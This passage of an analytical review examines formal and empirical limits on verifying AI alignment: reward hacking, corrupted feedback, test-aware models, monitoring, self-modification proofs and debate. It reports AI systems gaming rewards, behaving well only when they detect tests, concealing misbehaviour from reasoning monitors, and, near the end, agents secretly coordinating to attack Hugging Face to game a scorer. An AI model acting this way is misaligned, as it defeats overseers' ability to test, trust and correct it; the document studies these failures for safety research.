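The amount meant by "slightly" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting the program's running time does not solve the problem.

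They also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is much longer than the three contrived ones, because it must state the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true explanation has to include details like these and classify them as errors. If this argument is wrong, the objection to relying on simplicity still holds, since step 4 doesn't depend on it.

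The proofs allow any planner, and much of the ambiguity disappears once an observer restricts the planners. A common assumption is that people choose noisily, taking each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, a woman who takes cake over salad 73% of the time values cake about 1 point more, which rules out the anti-rational explanation. But an observer who assumes this will misread the tempted woman, because her mistakes all go in the same direction. Researchers have had some success inferring preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, which works if they have thought of the right bias.

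Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because no observation can establish them. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must share some of these assumptions, which developers could give to an AI. People don't share all of them. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. But ruling out the anti-rational explanation requires only the modest assumption that people's choices usually serve their wants. The theorem is therefore a small obstacle for an AI that carries out ordinary requests, but a serious one for an AI that decides which of someone's habits are mistakes.

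The problem is more serious still if the AI can influence the behaviour it learns from. A system that shows people manipulative adverts might conclude from their purchases that they love the products. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI may expect to gain by giving people wants that are extremely easy to satisfy, even if it assigns a very low probability to wants created by manipulation being genuine.

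### Feedback that may be wrong

People can also tell a system directly how well it is doing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when this feedback is unreliable. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an AI agent never finished the course because a bug let it score more points by crashing round in circles.

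Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever policy an agent follows, some possible true reward function makes its loss at least half the worst loss any agent could suffer. Suppose the agent must choose between two rooms, each worth between 0 and 1, and the feedback may be wrong in any way. If it always chooses room A, it loses 1 when A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.5 on average in that case and in the reverse case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

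The proof assumes that every pattern of error is possible and that the agent learns what a situation is worth only from feedback in that situation. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result can fail if the agent also gets reports on a situation from other situations. If at most q sources are faulty and the agent gets reports from 2q + 1 sources on each situation, the majority is always right, so three sources are enough when one is faulty.

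The agent can also choose at random among the options that look good, instead of always taking the highest score, which may be false. If 100 options look good and at most five of them have false scores, the agent will pick an option with a false score at most 5% of the time.

Cross-checking works only if the sources make different mistakes. Three human raters who are all convinced by the same confidently stated falsehood are no better than one. Running code and also having a person read it works better, because the same fault is less likely to get past both checks.

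### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Accurate feedback may still measure the wrong thing. Developers often use a proxy, a score that is easier to measure than what they care about. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Suppose an hour of a robot's cleaning is worth 2 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall, but the proxy reward counts every hour as 1. After five hours in the kitchen, the true reward is 10 and the proxy is 5. If the robot instead spends two hours in the kitchen and five in the hall, the proxy rises to 7 and the true reward falls to 9.

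Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. This is because both rewards are weighted sums of how often the agent does each thing, so if the weights differ by more than scale, some small shift in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

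The proof assumes the agent is free to make that shift. Suppose the robot has only three policies: do nothing, clean the kitchen for five hours, or clean both rooms for five hours each. The true rewards are 0, 10 and 15 and the proxy scores are 0, 5 and 10, so switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can't lower the true reward. When the set of policies is finite, there are generally useful proxies like this that differ from the true reward.

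The theorem also doesn't establish how much is lost. Großmann cites 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising a learned reward more strongly first improved performance on a more trustworthy measure and then reduced it. A developer who stopped early would have gained from the proxy. But stopping early doesn't help if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026), an earlier version of *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites a proof by Kwa and colleagues that a policy can then reach any proxy score without doing any better in reality.

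### Systems that pass the same tests

After training, developers have to infer what the system is aiming at. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests can't always tell an aligned system from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. The theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many interactions, that systems can respond to signs of testing, and that two systems behave identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost at once, because the last assumption makes the test results identical. Whether training produces such pairs is a separate, empirical question.

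For example, Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a 10 × 10 grid with deadly lava and a bridge that has blue guardrails in every test layout. The robust agent always avoids the lava, while the conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 times in tests and again in a "deployment" setting where guardrails appear only half the time.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
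|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have exposed the conditional agent. Varying the test environments therefore helps a great deal if testers change the right feature, but a language model may respond to cues no tester has noticed.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when told it was under evaluation and another when told it was in use. It learned to do this perfectly on new prompts from about 1,500 examples. He takes this as evidence that a natural bias towards simple behaviour won't prevent conditional policies. The evidence is weak because he trained the model to behave conditionally, which ordinary training may not do.

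The switch was also fragile. When he reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its answers contained no valid label. It gave the "in use" label once. A tester who tried different wordings would have noticed something was wrong.

He also derives a limit on how much such a system can get away with. Suppose it is equally likely to be in a test or in real use. The difference V between how it acts in the two settings satisfies

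V ≤ √(2I),

where I measures how much its observations reveal about which setting it is in. I is 0 if they reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they settle the matter. If I is 0.005, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in one setting than in the other. Making tests realistic therefore limits how far behaviour can diverge. But this is an average. A system that misbehaves in one real conversation in ten thousand, prompted by something that never appears in tests, stays well within the limit.

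Agarwal's result on finite evidence assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them, though only one is aligned. A verifier that checks only those inputs must judge both systems the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. The result doesn't require a system to recognise when it is being tested.

The result may not hold when engineers know something about how the system works. Suppose a payment system approves £1,000 and refuses £1,001. If engineers know that it applies a single upper limit and handles only whole pounds, they can work out from these two tests what it does with every amount. If its rule could be anything, they couldn't be sure how it would treat an untested amount even after a million tests. Testing a random sample can still put a likely upper limit on the failure rate in similar use, but that is a weaker guarantee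 than Agarwal has in mind.

Agarwal's argument about the internal structure of networks is less convincing. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but not its outputs. Agarwal holds that networks with the same output for every possible input can still differ in alignment, because internal structure determines what a system does when conditions change. But two such networks also behave identically under changed conditions, unless further training changes them differently. The argument also relies on a definition of alignment that depends on more than behaviour, while Agarwal's result on computational difficulty relies on one that depends on behaviour alone.

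### Can training reward what nobody sees?

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that neither training nor testing can take account of unobserved behaviour. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that somebody or something scores, so a policy that complies whenever it might be observed earns the same scores as one that always complies. Nobody can collect the missing evidence, because scoring behaviour means observing it. Baum and colleagues add that developers who keep retraining a system whenever they catch it breaking a rule select for systems that don't get caught.

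The argument holds for a system that can tell with certainty when it is unobserved. Under the same policy, a system that is never certain has to comply all the time. Developers can also score behaviour that a system wrongly classifies as unobserved, but this works only while the system can't recognise the test.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), a follow-up, notes that even if developers catch every violation, a system that has learned a rule as a fixed penalty will break it for a large enough gain. Nayebi's ranked scores are designed to prevent this. For rules that nothing should outweigh, the follow-up recommends removing the forbidden option instead of relying on the system not to choose it. Moon and Varshney's verified framework does this for a fixed list of actions. This approach works without knowing what the system is aiming at, but only for violations that someone can specify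 in advance. For other rules, the follow-up suggests putting less pressure on systems to reach their goals, which makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

The best-known study of the problem is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

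The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that recognising a test made covert actions rarer and that not recognising one made them more common, so they couldn't rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement. Santos-Grueiro describes the same ambiguity, which appeared here in models that nobody had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests.

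Großmann reports that models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after Deckenbach and colleagues trained them on texts describing evaluation procedures. Knowing about tests can therefore make a model look safer. Großmann also cites 2026 work by Kale and colleagues, who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when the monitored agents know about it.

Evaluators can no longer safely assume that a current model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. But this evidence doesn't show that most good behaviour in tests is faked. A model may refuse a harmful request in either case and simply be more careful when it notices a test.

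### What access to the inside adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show the value of internal evidence. Alice stays in with a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the tens. Staying in fits both explanations. If Alice were a program, a reader could distinguish them by examining her code, since one version estimates her chances of winning from the cards and stays in when they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and stays in when they are bad.

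But this works only if a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. Neither brains nor neural networks come with reliable labels, so the researcher has to establish what each internal signal means. Santos-Grueiro likewise argues that if an aligned AI model and a conditional one compute their answers differently, a record of their internal activity can distinguish them even when their answers match. He doesn't claim that current tools can do this.

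In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models used to score it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This suggests that auditors do better with more access than conversation alone, but four teams is a small sample, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

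In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity. The detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their test sets while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. The researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence. Because the researchers knew which answers were deceptive, the study doesn't show that detectors work where behaviour gives no clue.

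A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity. Großmann quotes an agent that took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. This note makes it much less likely that the agent had misunderstood its instructions, which the attack alone could not rule out. However, Großmann also cites 2025 work by Baker, Korbak and their colleagues showing that training models against monitors of their reasoning can teach them to conceal misbehaviour. Written reasoning may therefore remain useful evidence only if developers avoid using it as a training signal.

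### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be a larger version of the auditing contest. One group would prepare many pairs of models that give matching answers on a large set of tests, with one model in each pair misbehaving when a hidden cue appears. Other groups would try to identify that model, some from the answers alone and some with access to the weights but not the training data. If the groups with the weights succeeded far more often, interpretability would be detecting differences that behavioural tests miss. If they did little better than guessing, the main reply to Santos-Grueiro would be much weaker.

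The contest should include conditional models that arose from ordinary training, since a planted switch may be unusually easy to find. Researchers first have to discover such models, and how often they find them would help show whether these theorems describe a common outcome or a rare one.

Developers can also estimate how well models tell tests from real use by training a classifier, or the model itself, to sort a mix of the two. If it sorts them accurately, the tests contain cues that distinguish them from real use. Poor accuracy would be encouraging, though a better classifier might still find a cue.

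No experiment that scores an AI's guesses can settle what a person really wants, because the scoring requires a standard for which of her choices are mistakes. Researchers could use the choices she stands by after reflection as that standard, and test whether an AI predicts them differently under different normative assumptions. If most reasonable assumptions gave the same predictions, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would matter little in practice.

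## Whether a guarantee can survive self-modification, and whether a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system

A proof or test covers only the system examined. If that system then rewrites its code or builds a successor, the guarantee may not hold for the new system. The new system may also be more capable than whoever has to check it. One argument that guarantees can't survive such changes relies on Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

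### Löb's theorem

Let S be a consistent formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic, and let A be any statement. By Löb's theorem, if S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S proves A. S can therefore prove that its having a proof of A would make A true only when it can prove A itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by a short argument.

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
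2. Add "not A" to S as an axiom, and call the new system T. T proves that S does not prove A, because otherwise A would hold.
3. If S does not prove A, adding "not A" to it can't create a contradiction. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. T is therefore inconsistent, which means that S proves A.

### Why an agent that needs proof cannot trust its successor

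*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed that this causes trouble for an AI that acts only on proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act once it has verified a condition A. The machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same system S. When the assistant reports success, the machine can conclude that S proves A, but not that A is true, because it has no general rule that whatever S proves is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

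A successor is harder to trust than an assistant because there is no proof to check yet. Suppose an agent wants to build a more capable successor that will act only when S proves the action safe. The agent isn't clever enough to predict the successor's actions, so it can't examine them in advance. Nor can it simply argue that the actions will be safe because S will have proved them safe, since Löb's theorem blocks that step. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider it vital that an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

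A stronger proof system helps only for a limited number of generations. An agent that has the extra axiom "whatever S proves is true" can trust a successor that uses S, but the successor lacks that axiom and can't trust a successor of its own. Adding ten such axioms one at a time, each about the system before it, is enough for ten generations.

Weaver considers letting the machine act on a proof of "S proves A" as it would on a proof of A. This solves the problem with the assistant, but the machine might still prove "either A holds or S proves A" without being able to prove either half. His own solution extends S with the term "assertible", which means roughly that a perfect justification exists. The extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and it avoids contradiction by having no rule that leads from "A is assertible" to A. Designers could let the machine act when it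 proves that A is assertible. Weaver shows that if S proves only truths, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible, but people still have to judge whether S proves only truths.

The obstacle also affects some common models of rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) develops a version of the theorem for agents with bounded resources, so limited memory doesn't automatically remove the problem.

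But few AI systems decide what to do by proving theorems, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out. It adds that a proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, so such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. The obstacle therefore probably won't stop today's systems from improving themselves, but this doesn't make them safe, because a system that doesn't need proof may approve a bad successor. The obstacle would become a practical problem if developers built an AI that approved successors only by proof, and the obstacle made it keep rejecting good ones.

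### Trusting later beliefs without proving them right

An agent that reasons with probabilities can trust itself in a weaker sense. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it sees more proofs and has more time to think. Conditional on its later considering a statement more than 95% likely, the reasoner gives that statement a probability of at least about 95%, even if it now thinks the statement is unlikely. If it sees a 20% chance that it will later be this confident, it should already give the statement a probability of at least about 19%.

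Self-reference could still cause trouble. Take the sentence "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so a reasoner that knew this should give it a probability near 0 instead of trusting its future self. Garrabrant and colleagues' reasoner does this, but if it knows only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns roughly 0.5. It can trust its later beliefs without contradiction because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, the self-trust property gives it only limited-precision access to them.

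This is trust in the accuracy of later beliefs, and an agent could have it while its goals changed for the worse. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so people can't use it to judge how far to trust the reasoner at a particular time.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study whether an agent would want to modify itself. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. One such agent chooses its whole policy at once. If outcomes depend only on the agent's behaviour, every policy that involves self-modification has an alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

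Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its choices in one decision never has to trust a later version of itself. Their theorem for an agent that chooses one action at a time assumes that the agent coordinates well with its other choices. This assumption can fail. Suppose an agent must choose between a green and a red button twice, forgetting its first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Even a better theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its properties, so the agent would have to be safe to begin with.

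### Predicting whether safety will survive the next change

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether someone outside the system could predict the effect of a change. He represents self-modification as a rule that takes any program and returns its next version, and proves that for some rules no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the change will preserve its safety status. If the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, then keeping the same safety status is itself a behavioural property, so Rice's theorem applies. The proof assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers is unsafe both before and after the change.

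He infers that no algorithm can tell whether a system that is known to be safe will stay safe. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program is safe if it answers every request, and the change makes it answer only one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them.

The inference does hold for other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers its first request, and the next version runs the old program on the second request before answering the first. A safe program may respond to the second request by simulating some machine M. The next version is then safe if and only if M halts, which no algorithm can decide for every M.

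Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a system can be certified safe forever only if its behaviour has stopped changing, which limits such certificates to narrow AI. A counterexample refutes this. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every request, and the rule that produces its next version compares its answers to the first two requests. If both answers are the same number n, the next version answers every request with n + 1. Otherwise, the next version never answers anything. A program that starts by answering every request with 0 therefore stays safe forever, although its behaviour changes with every version.

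The theorem covers this rule, so no algorithm can predict its effect on every program. But the rule turns a program that always answers 0 into one that always answers 1, then one that always answers 2, and so on. The program's behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

### Adopting only changes that come with a proof

The same induction works for a more useful system. Suppose the system adopts a change only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version meets the specification and that it will submit its own changes to the same checker. If the first version meets the specification and the proof system is reliable, every later version meets it too.

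Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a guarantee from surviving self-modification if the proof checker stays outside the part that the AI can rewrite. People decide once that the proof system is reliable, so the AI never has to prove it. The AI could propose a faster checker by proving that the new one accepts only what the old one would. It couldn't justify a stronger proof system this way, so people would have to approve that themselves.

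In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for this approach in programming languages that let a program change itself. Amin holds that requiring proofs makes it possible to establish properties of the whole system. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is an older example. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

But the checker also rejects some good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no checker that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else. As in the halting proof, the checker fails on a candidate that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. No program can do even the easier task of finding one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, whether or not it can read the code that generates the proposals.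 They also show that a checker that requires proof misses infinitely many real improvements, partly because proving an improvement can require proving that the old program never finishes a task, which no procedure can confirm in every case.

A system can still improve through the changes it can prove. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply to a system limited to certain permitted changes, but objects that such a system gives up some capacity to improve. He also points out that a system that runs its new version before the check is finished acts without a certificate until then. The system can avoid this by running the old version until the check is done, though this delays the change.

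A proof guarantees only the property it covers. Many developers would accept a change because it raises a test score, and Moser and colleagues show how that can go wrong without any deception. In their example, a benchmark gives a program one point for each task it completes within a time limit. The first program completes all its tasks, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. The results for ten tasks are as follows.

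| Updates accepted | Tasks completed within the limit | Tasks completed eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update raises the score while the program gets worse. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't address how fast such losses could grow if the system adapted to the testing schedule.

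Nobody can yet prove much about a change to a large language model's weights. Moon and Varshney's framework avoids this problem because its proof makes no assumptions about the model. If developers retrain or replace the model, the proof still covers the actions that go through the framework, as long as the framework itself stays the same.

Researchers could test how much a proof requirement limits self-improvement by running two copies of a self-improving system, one that adopts only proved changes and one that adopts any change that passes its tests. If the first soon stopped improving, keeping a lasting certificate would severely limit self-improvement, even though the theorems allow such a certificate.

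### Tests that a changing system always passes

Gumbau Mezquita has a separate result about verifiers that examine only finitely many inputs and pass any system that behaves correctly on them. For each such verifier, he constructs a sequence of versions that all pass and are all unsafe. For example, if the verifier tests inputs 0 to t at stage t, version t behaves correctly on those inputs and badly on all the others. Adding another test at every stage doesn't help, because the next version behaves correctly on that input too and still behaves badly on the untested ones.

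The construction depends on knowing the test inputs in advance, so a verifier can counter it by choosing them at random after the developers have finalized the version. If a version fails on 5% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one failure. Random tests are much less likely to catch failures that happen once in a million inputs, and these may be the ones that matter.

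Gumbau Mezquita argues that every practical verifier is in this position, since nobody can examine infinitely many inputs. But a verifier that can read the code may be able to use a proof that covers every input.

### Supervisors of supervisors

If people can't check an advanced AI themselves, they could have a second AI supervise it, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no such chain gives an unconditional guarantee, because nobody can certify that the last supervisor will keep working correctly as it changes. He adds that a weaker supervisor would see only part of what the system does, while a supervisor strong enough to see everything would be as hard to certify as the system itself.

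The theorem assumes that every supervisor can modify itself and that some modifications would break it, but developers can choose a supervisor whose code never changes. The argument about weaker supervisors is also incomplete, because a weak supervisor can reject whatever it can't follow and require the stronger system to supply evidence. For example, the proof checker in Dafny doesn't need to be as capable as the AI that wrote the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Yampolskiy overlooks the same possibility when he claims that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent.

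### What a weak judge can learn from a debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method for questions that have no short proof a judge could check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who wins.

Suppose one debater claims there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. The opponent asks for separate counts of the primes below 50 and those from 50 up. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of the debater's counts must be wrong, and the opponent challenges that one. They keep halving the range until, after at most seven rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For all the numbers with up to 100 digits, the debate would take about 330 rounds, while a judge working alone might have to check 10^100 numbers.

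Irving and colleagues prove that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The judge's time is limited in the same way. On its own, such a judge could solve only problems in the much narrower class P, and with a single proof to check it could solve those in NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for a problem of size n, the judge needs to look at only about log n places in the transcript, up to a constant factor. If n is a million and the factor is 1, that is about 20 places.

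Debate therefore refutes the general claim that a supervisor must match the system it supervises. It doesn't overcome the halting problem, since PSPACE contains only decidable questions. The theorem also assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge always judges the final step correctly. A human judge may believe a persuasive falsehood, and two debaters that both want to mislead the judge could agree not to expose each other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls the connection with PSPACE a promising analogy.

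In a debate about whether any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes a model cause harm, a debater who says yes can win by producing such a prompt for the judge to test. If the debater fails to produce one, that establishes the model's safety only if the debater would have found a harmful prompt if one existed. The judge can be less capable than the model, as long as a debater is at least as capable as the model.

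### Debaters with limited computing power

In the debate about primes, the opponent had to know which count was wrong, and real systems can't play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the work debaters must do. Suppose a full check of an answer would take T steps, some requiring human judgement. If one debater supplies the evidence for the answer, both debaters need only do work proportional to T. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is.

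This assumes that people always give the same judgement when asked the same question. If their judgements vary at random, the protocol also requires that small shifts in them don't change the overall result too much. When a shift can change the result by at most K times its own size, the number of judgements grows with K². Correct answers then win at least 60% of the time and incorrect ones at most 40%, and repeating the debate would widen this gap. Both versions require breaking the check into steps that people can judge, and there may be no way to do that for a question like "is this AI's plan good for humanity?"

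A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake by how they break an argument into steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a debater might support a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, only one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the argument is wrong, but neither debater can work out which claim is false.

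In prover-estimator debate, the second debater gives each smaller claim a probability instead of working out whether it is true. If 100 claims look alike, it can give each one a 99% chance of being true. These estimates imply about one false claim, so they don't support a conclusion that needs all 100 to be true. The first debater can't easily show that an estimate is wrong, because it can't identify the false claim either. The guarantee still requires a stable conclusion, meaning roughly one that tiny errors in the estimates would not change.

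The theorems don't show whether people and current AI systems meet these conditions. Early experiments were far simpler than supervising an advanced AI. Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier. A more informative experiment would use hard questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges don't, and reward one debater for defending a wrong answer. The experimenters would then repeat it with increasingly capable debaters and the same judges. If the judges' accuracy held steady or rose, people could have some confidence in debate as a way to supervise systems more capable than themselves. If it fell, relying on debate would become more dangerous as debaters improved, despite the theorems about perfect play.

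## Whether worst cases matter, and how much error is tolerable

A judge who can't check everything will sometimes be wrong, and so will a verifier that relies on random tests. Even for containment, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the error rate can at best be small, not zero. How much these errors matter depends on how often difficult cases come up and how much damage one mistake can do.

Critics of the impossibility theorems regard the difficult cases as contrived. Nobody would deploy a program that runs its checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, and CSER thinks it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Großmann replies, correctly, that a general guarantee has to hold in rare cases too, but many developers would settle for less. A more worrying reply is that a capable system under pressure to succeed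 may search for the cases its checks miss, however rare they are among ordinary programs. Yampolskiy fears that a mistake could end humanity, in which case nobody could correct it.

### Random programs and programs written to win

Pérez-Acle measured how often difficult cases arise by chance. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. His safety test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted those that had not performed the forbidden action by then.

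To score the test, he needed to know what each program would eventually do, so he counted a program only if it stopped, provably repeated itself or was clearly safe, for instance because its text lacked the forbidden instruction. Leaving out the rest may make errors look rarer than they are, since the programs he couldn't classify may be the ones most like those in the proofs.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program with four instructions but wrongly permitted 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24. For these longer programs, the error fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

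Half of the unsafe programs performed the forbidden action within about six steps, and even among those with 24 instructions, 99.9% had done so by step 33. But no fixed number of test steps can catch every unsafe program, because a program can count down from any number before it acts. One of Pérez-Acle's examples counts down from d and acts at step 2d + 3, so a 1,000-step test misses it if d is 500.

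He also ran the Goldbach program, which acts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper. For each of eight gatekeepers, Pérez-Acle generated an opponent that did the opposite of the gatekeeper's verdict, and he repeated the test with eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran its opponent for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran its opponent for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that tossed a coin. The opponents were a few hundred characters long, so accepting only short programs would not have prevented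 these errors.

### The error that longer tests did not remove

Pérez-Acle's confidentiality test ran each program twice, once with the secret set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and compared what the program published. In tests of 128 steps or more, it never passed a program that leaked the secret. But at every test length from 64 to 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the programs' length.

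All the wrongly rejected programs he examined published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. Suppose a program publishes a 7 every two steps if the secret is 0 and every three steps if it is 1. After 12 steps, one list has six 7s and the other has four. After 12,000 steps, they have 6,000 and 4,000. The complete sequences are identical, but the test always compares lists of different lengths. The test made no errors on the 305,340 compliant programs that stopped in both runs before it ended.

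A tester could accept two lists whenever the shorter one matches the start of the longer one. This rule would clear the slow and fast publishers, but it would also clear a program that leaks by publishing a 0 for one secret and nothing for the other.

This error reduces the test's usefulness rather than its safety, because the test rejects compliant programs. Rejecting them is an error only under a rule that ignores timing. An observer who timed publication could learn the secret, so in many real settings the test would be right to reject these programs.

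### From random programs to trained systems

The simulations support one of the critics' claims, that the obstruction is rare when nobody is looking for it. As Pérez-Acle says, they don't estimate how deployed agents behave. A different way of generating programs would also give different rates. A random sequence of 24 instructions seldom does anything useful, whereas training adjusts a far larger system until it scores well. That system may then work for days in situations that no short test covers.

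The simulations also show how easily a search can find rare cases. About 1.6% of the random programs were unsafe, and the eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs that had 24 instructions, the longest length. Roughly one 24-instruction program in 200 therefore passed the test and later performed the forbidden action, so drawing about 200 at random would be enough to find one. Training searches much more efficiently than random drawing, so it might find a far rarer way around a check if doing so improved the score. If the violation didn't improve the score, training would not particularly favor it.

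Researchers could measure this effect by training systems under increasing pressure to succeed while a fast check penalises violations. They would use a slower, more thorough check, kept out of training, to count the violations the fast one missed. If missed violations grew more common as the pressure increased, the rarity of difficult cases among random programs would offer little reassurance.

### The Hugging Face incident

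An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about what agents do under such pressure. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could get passing scores on the impossible exercises.

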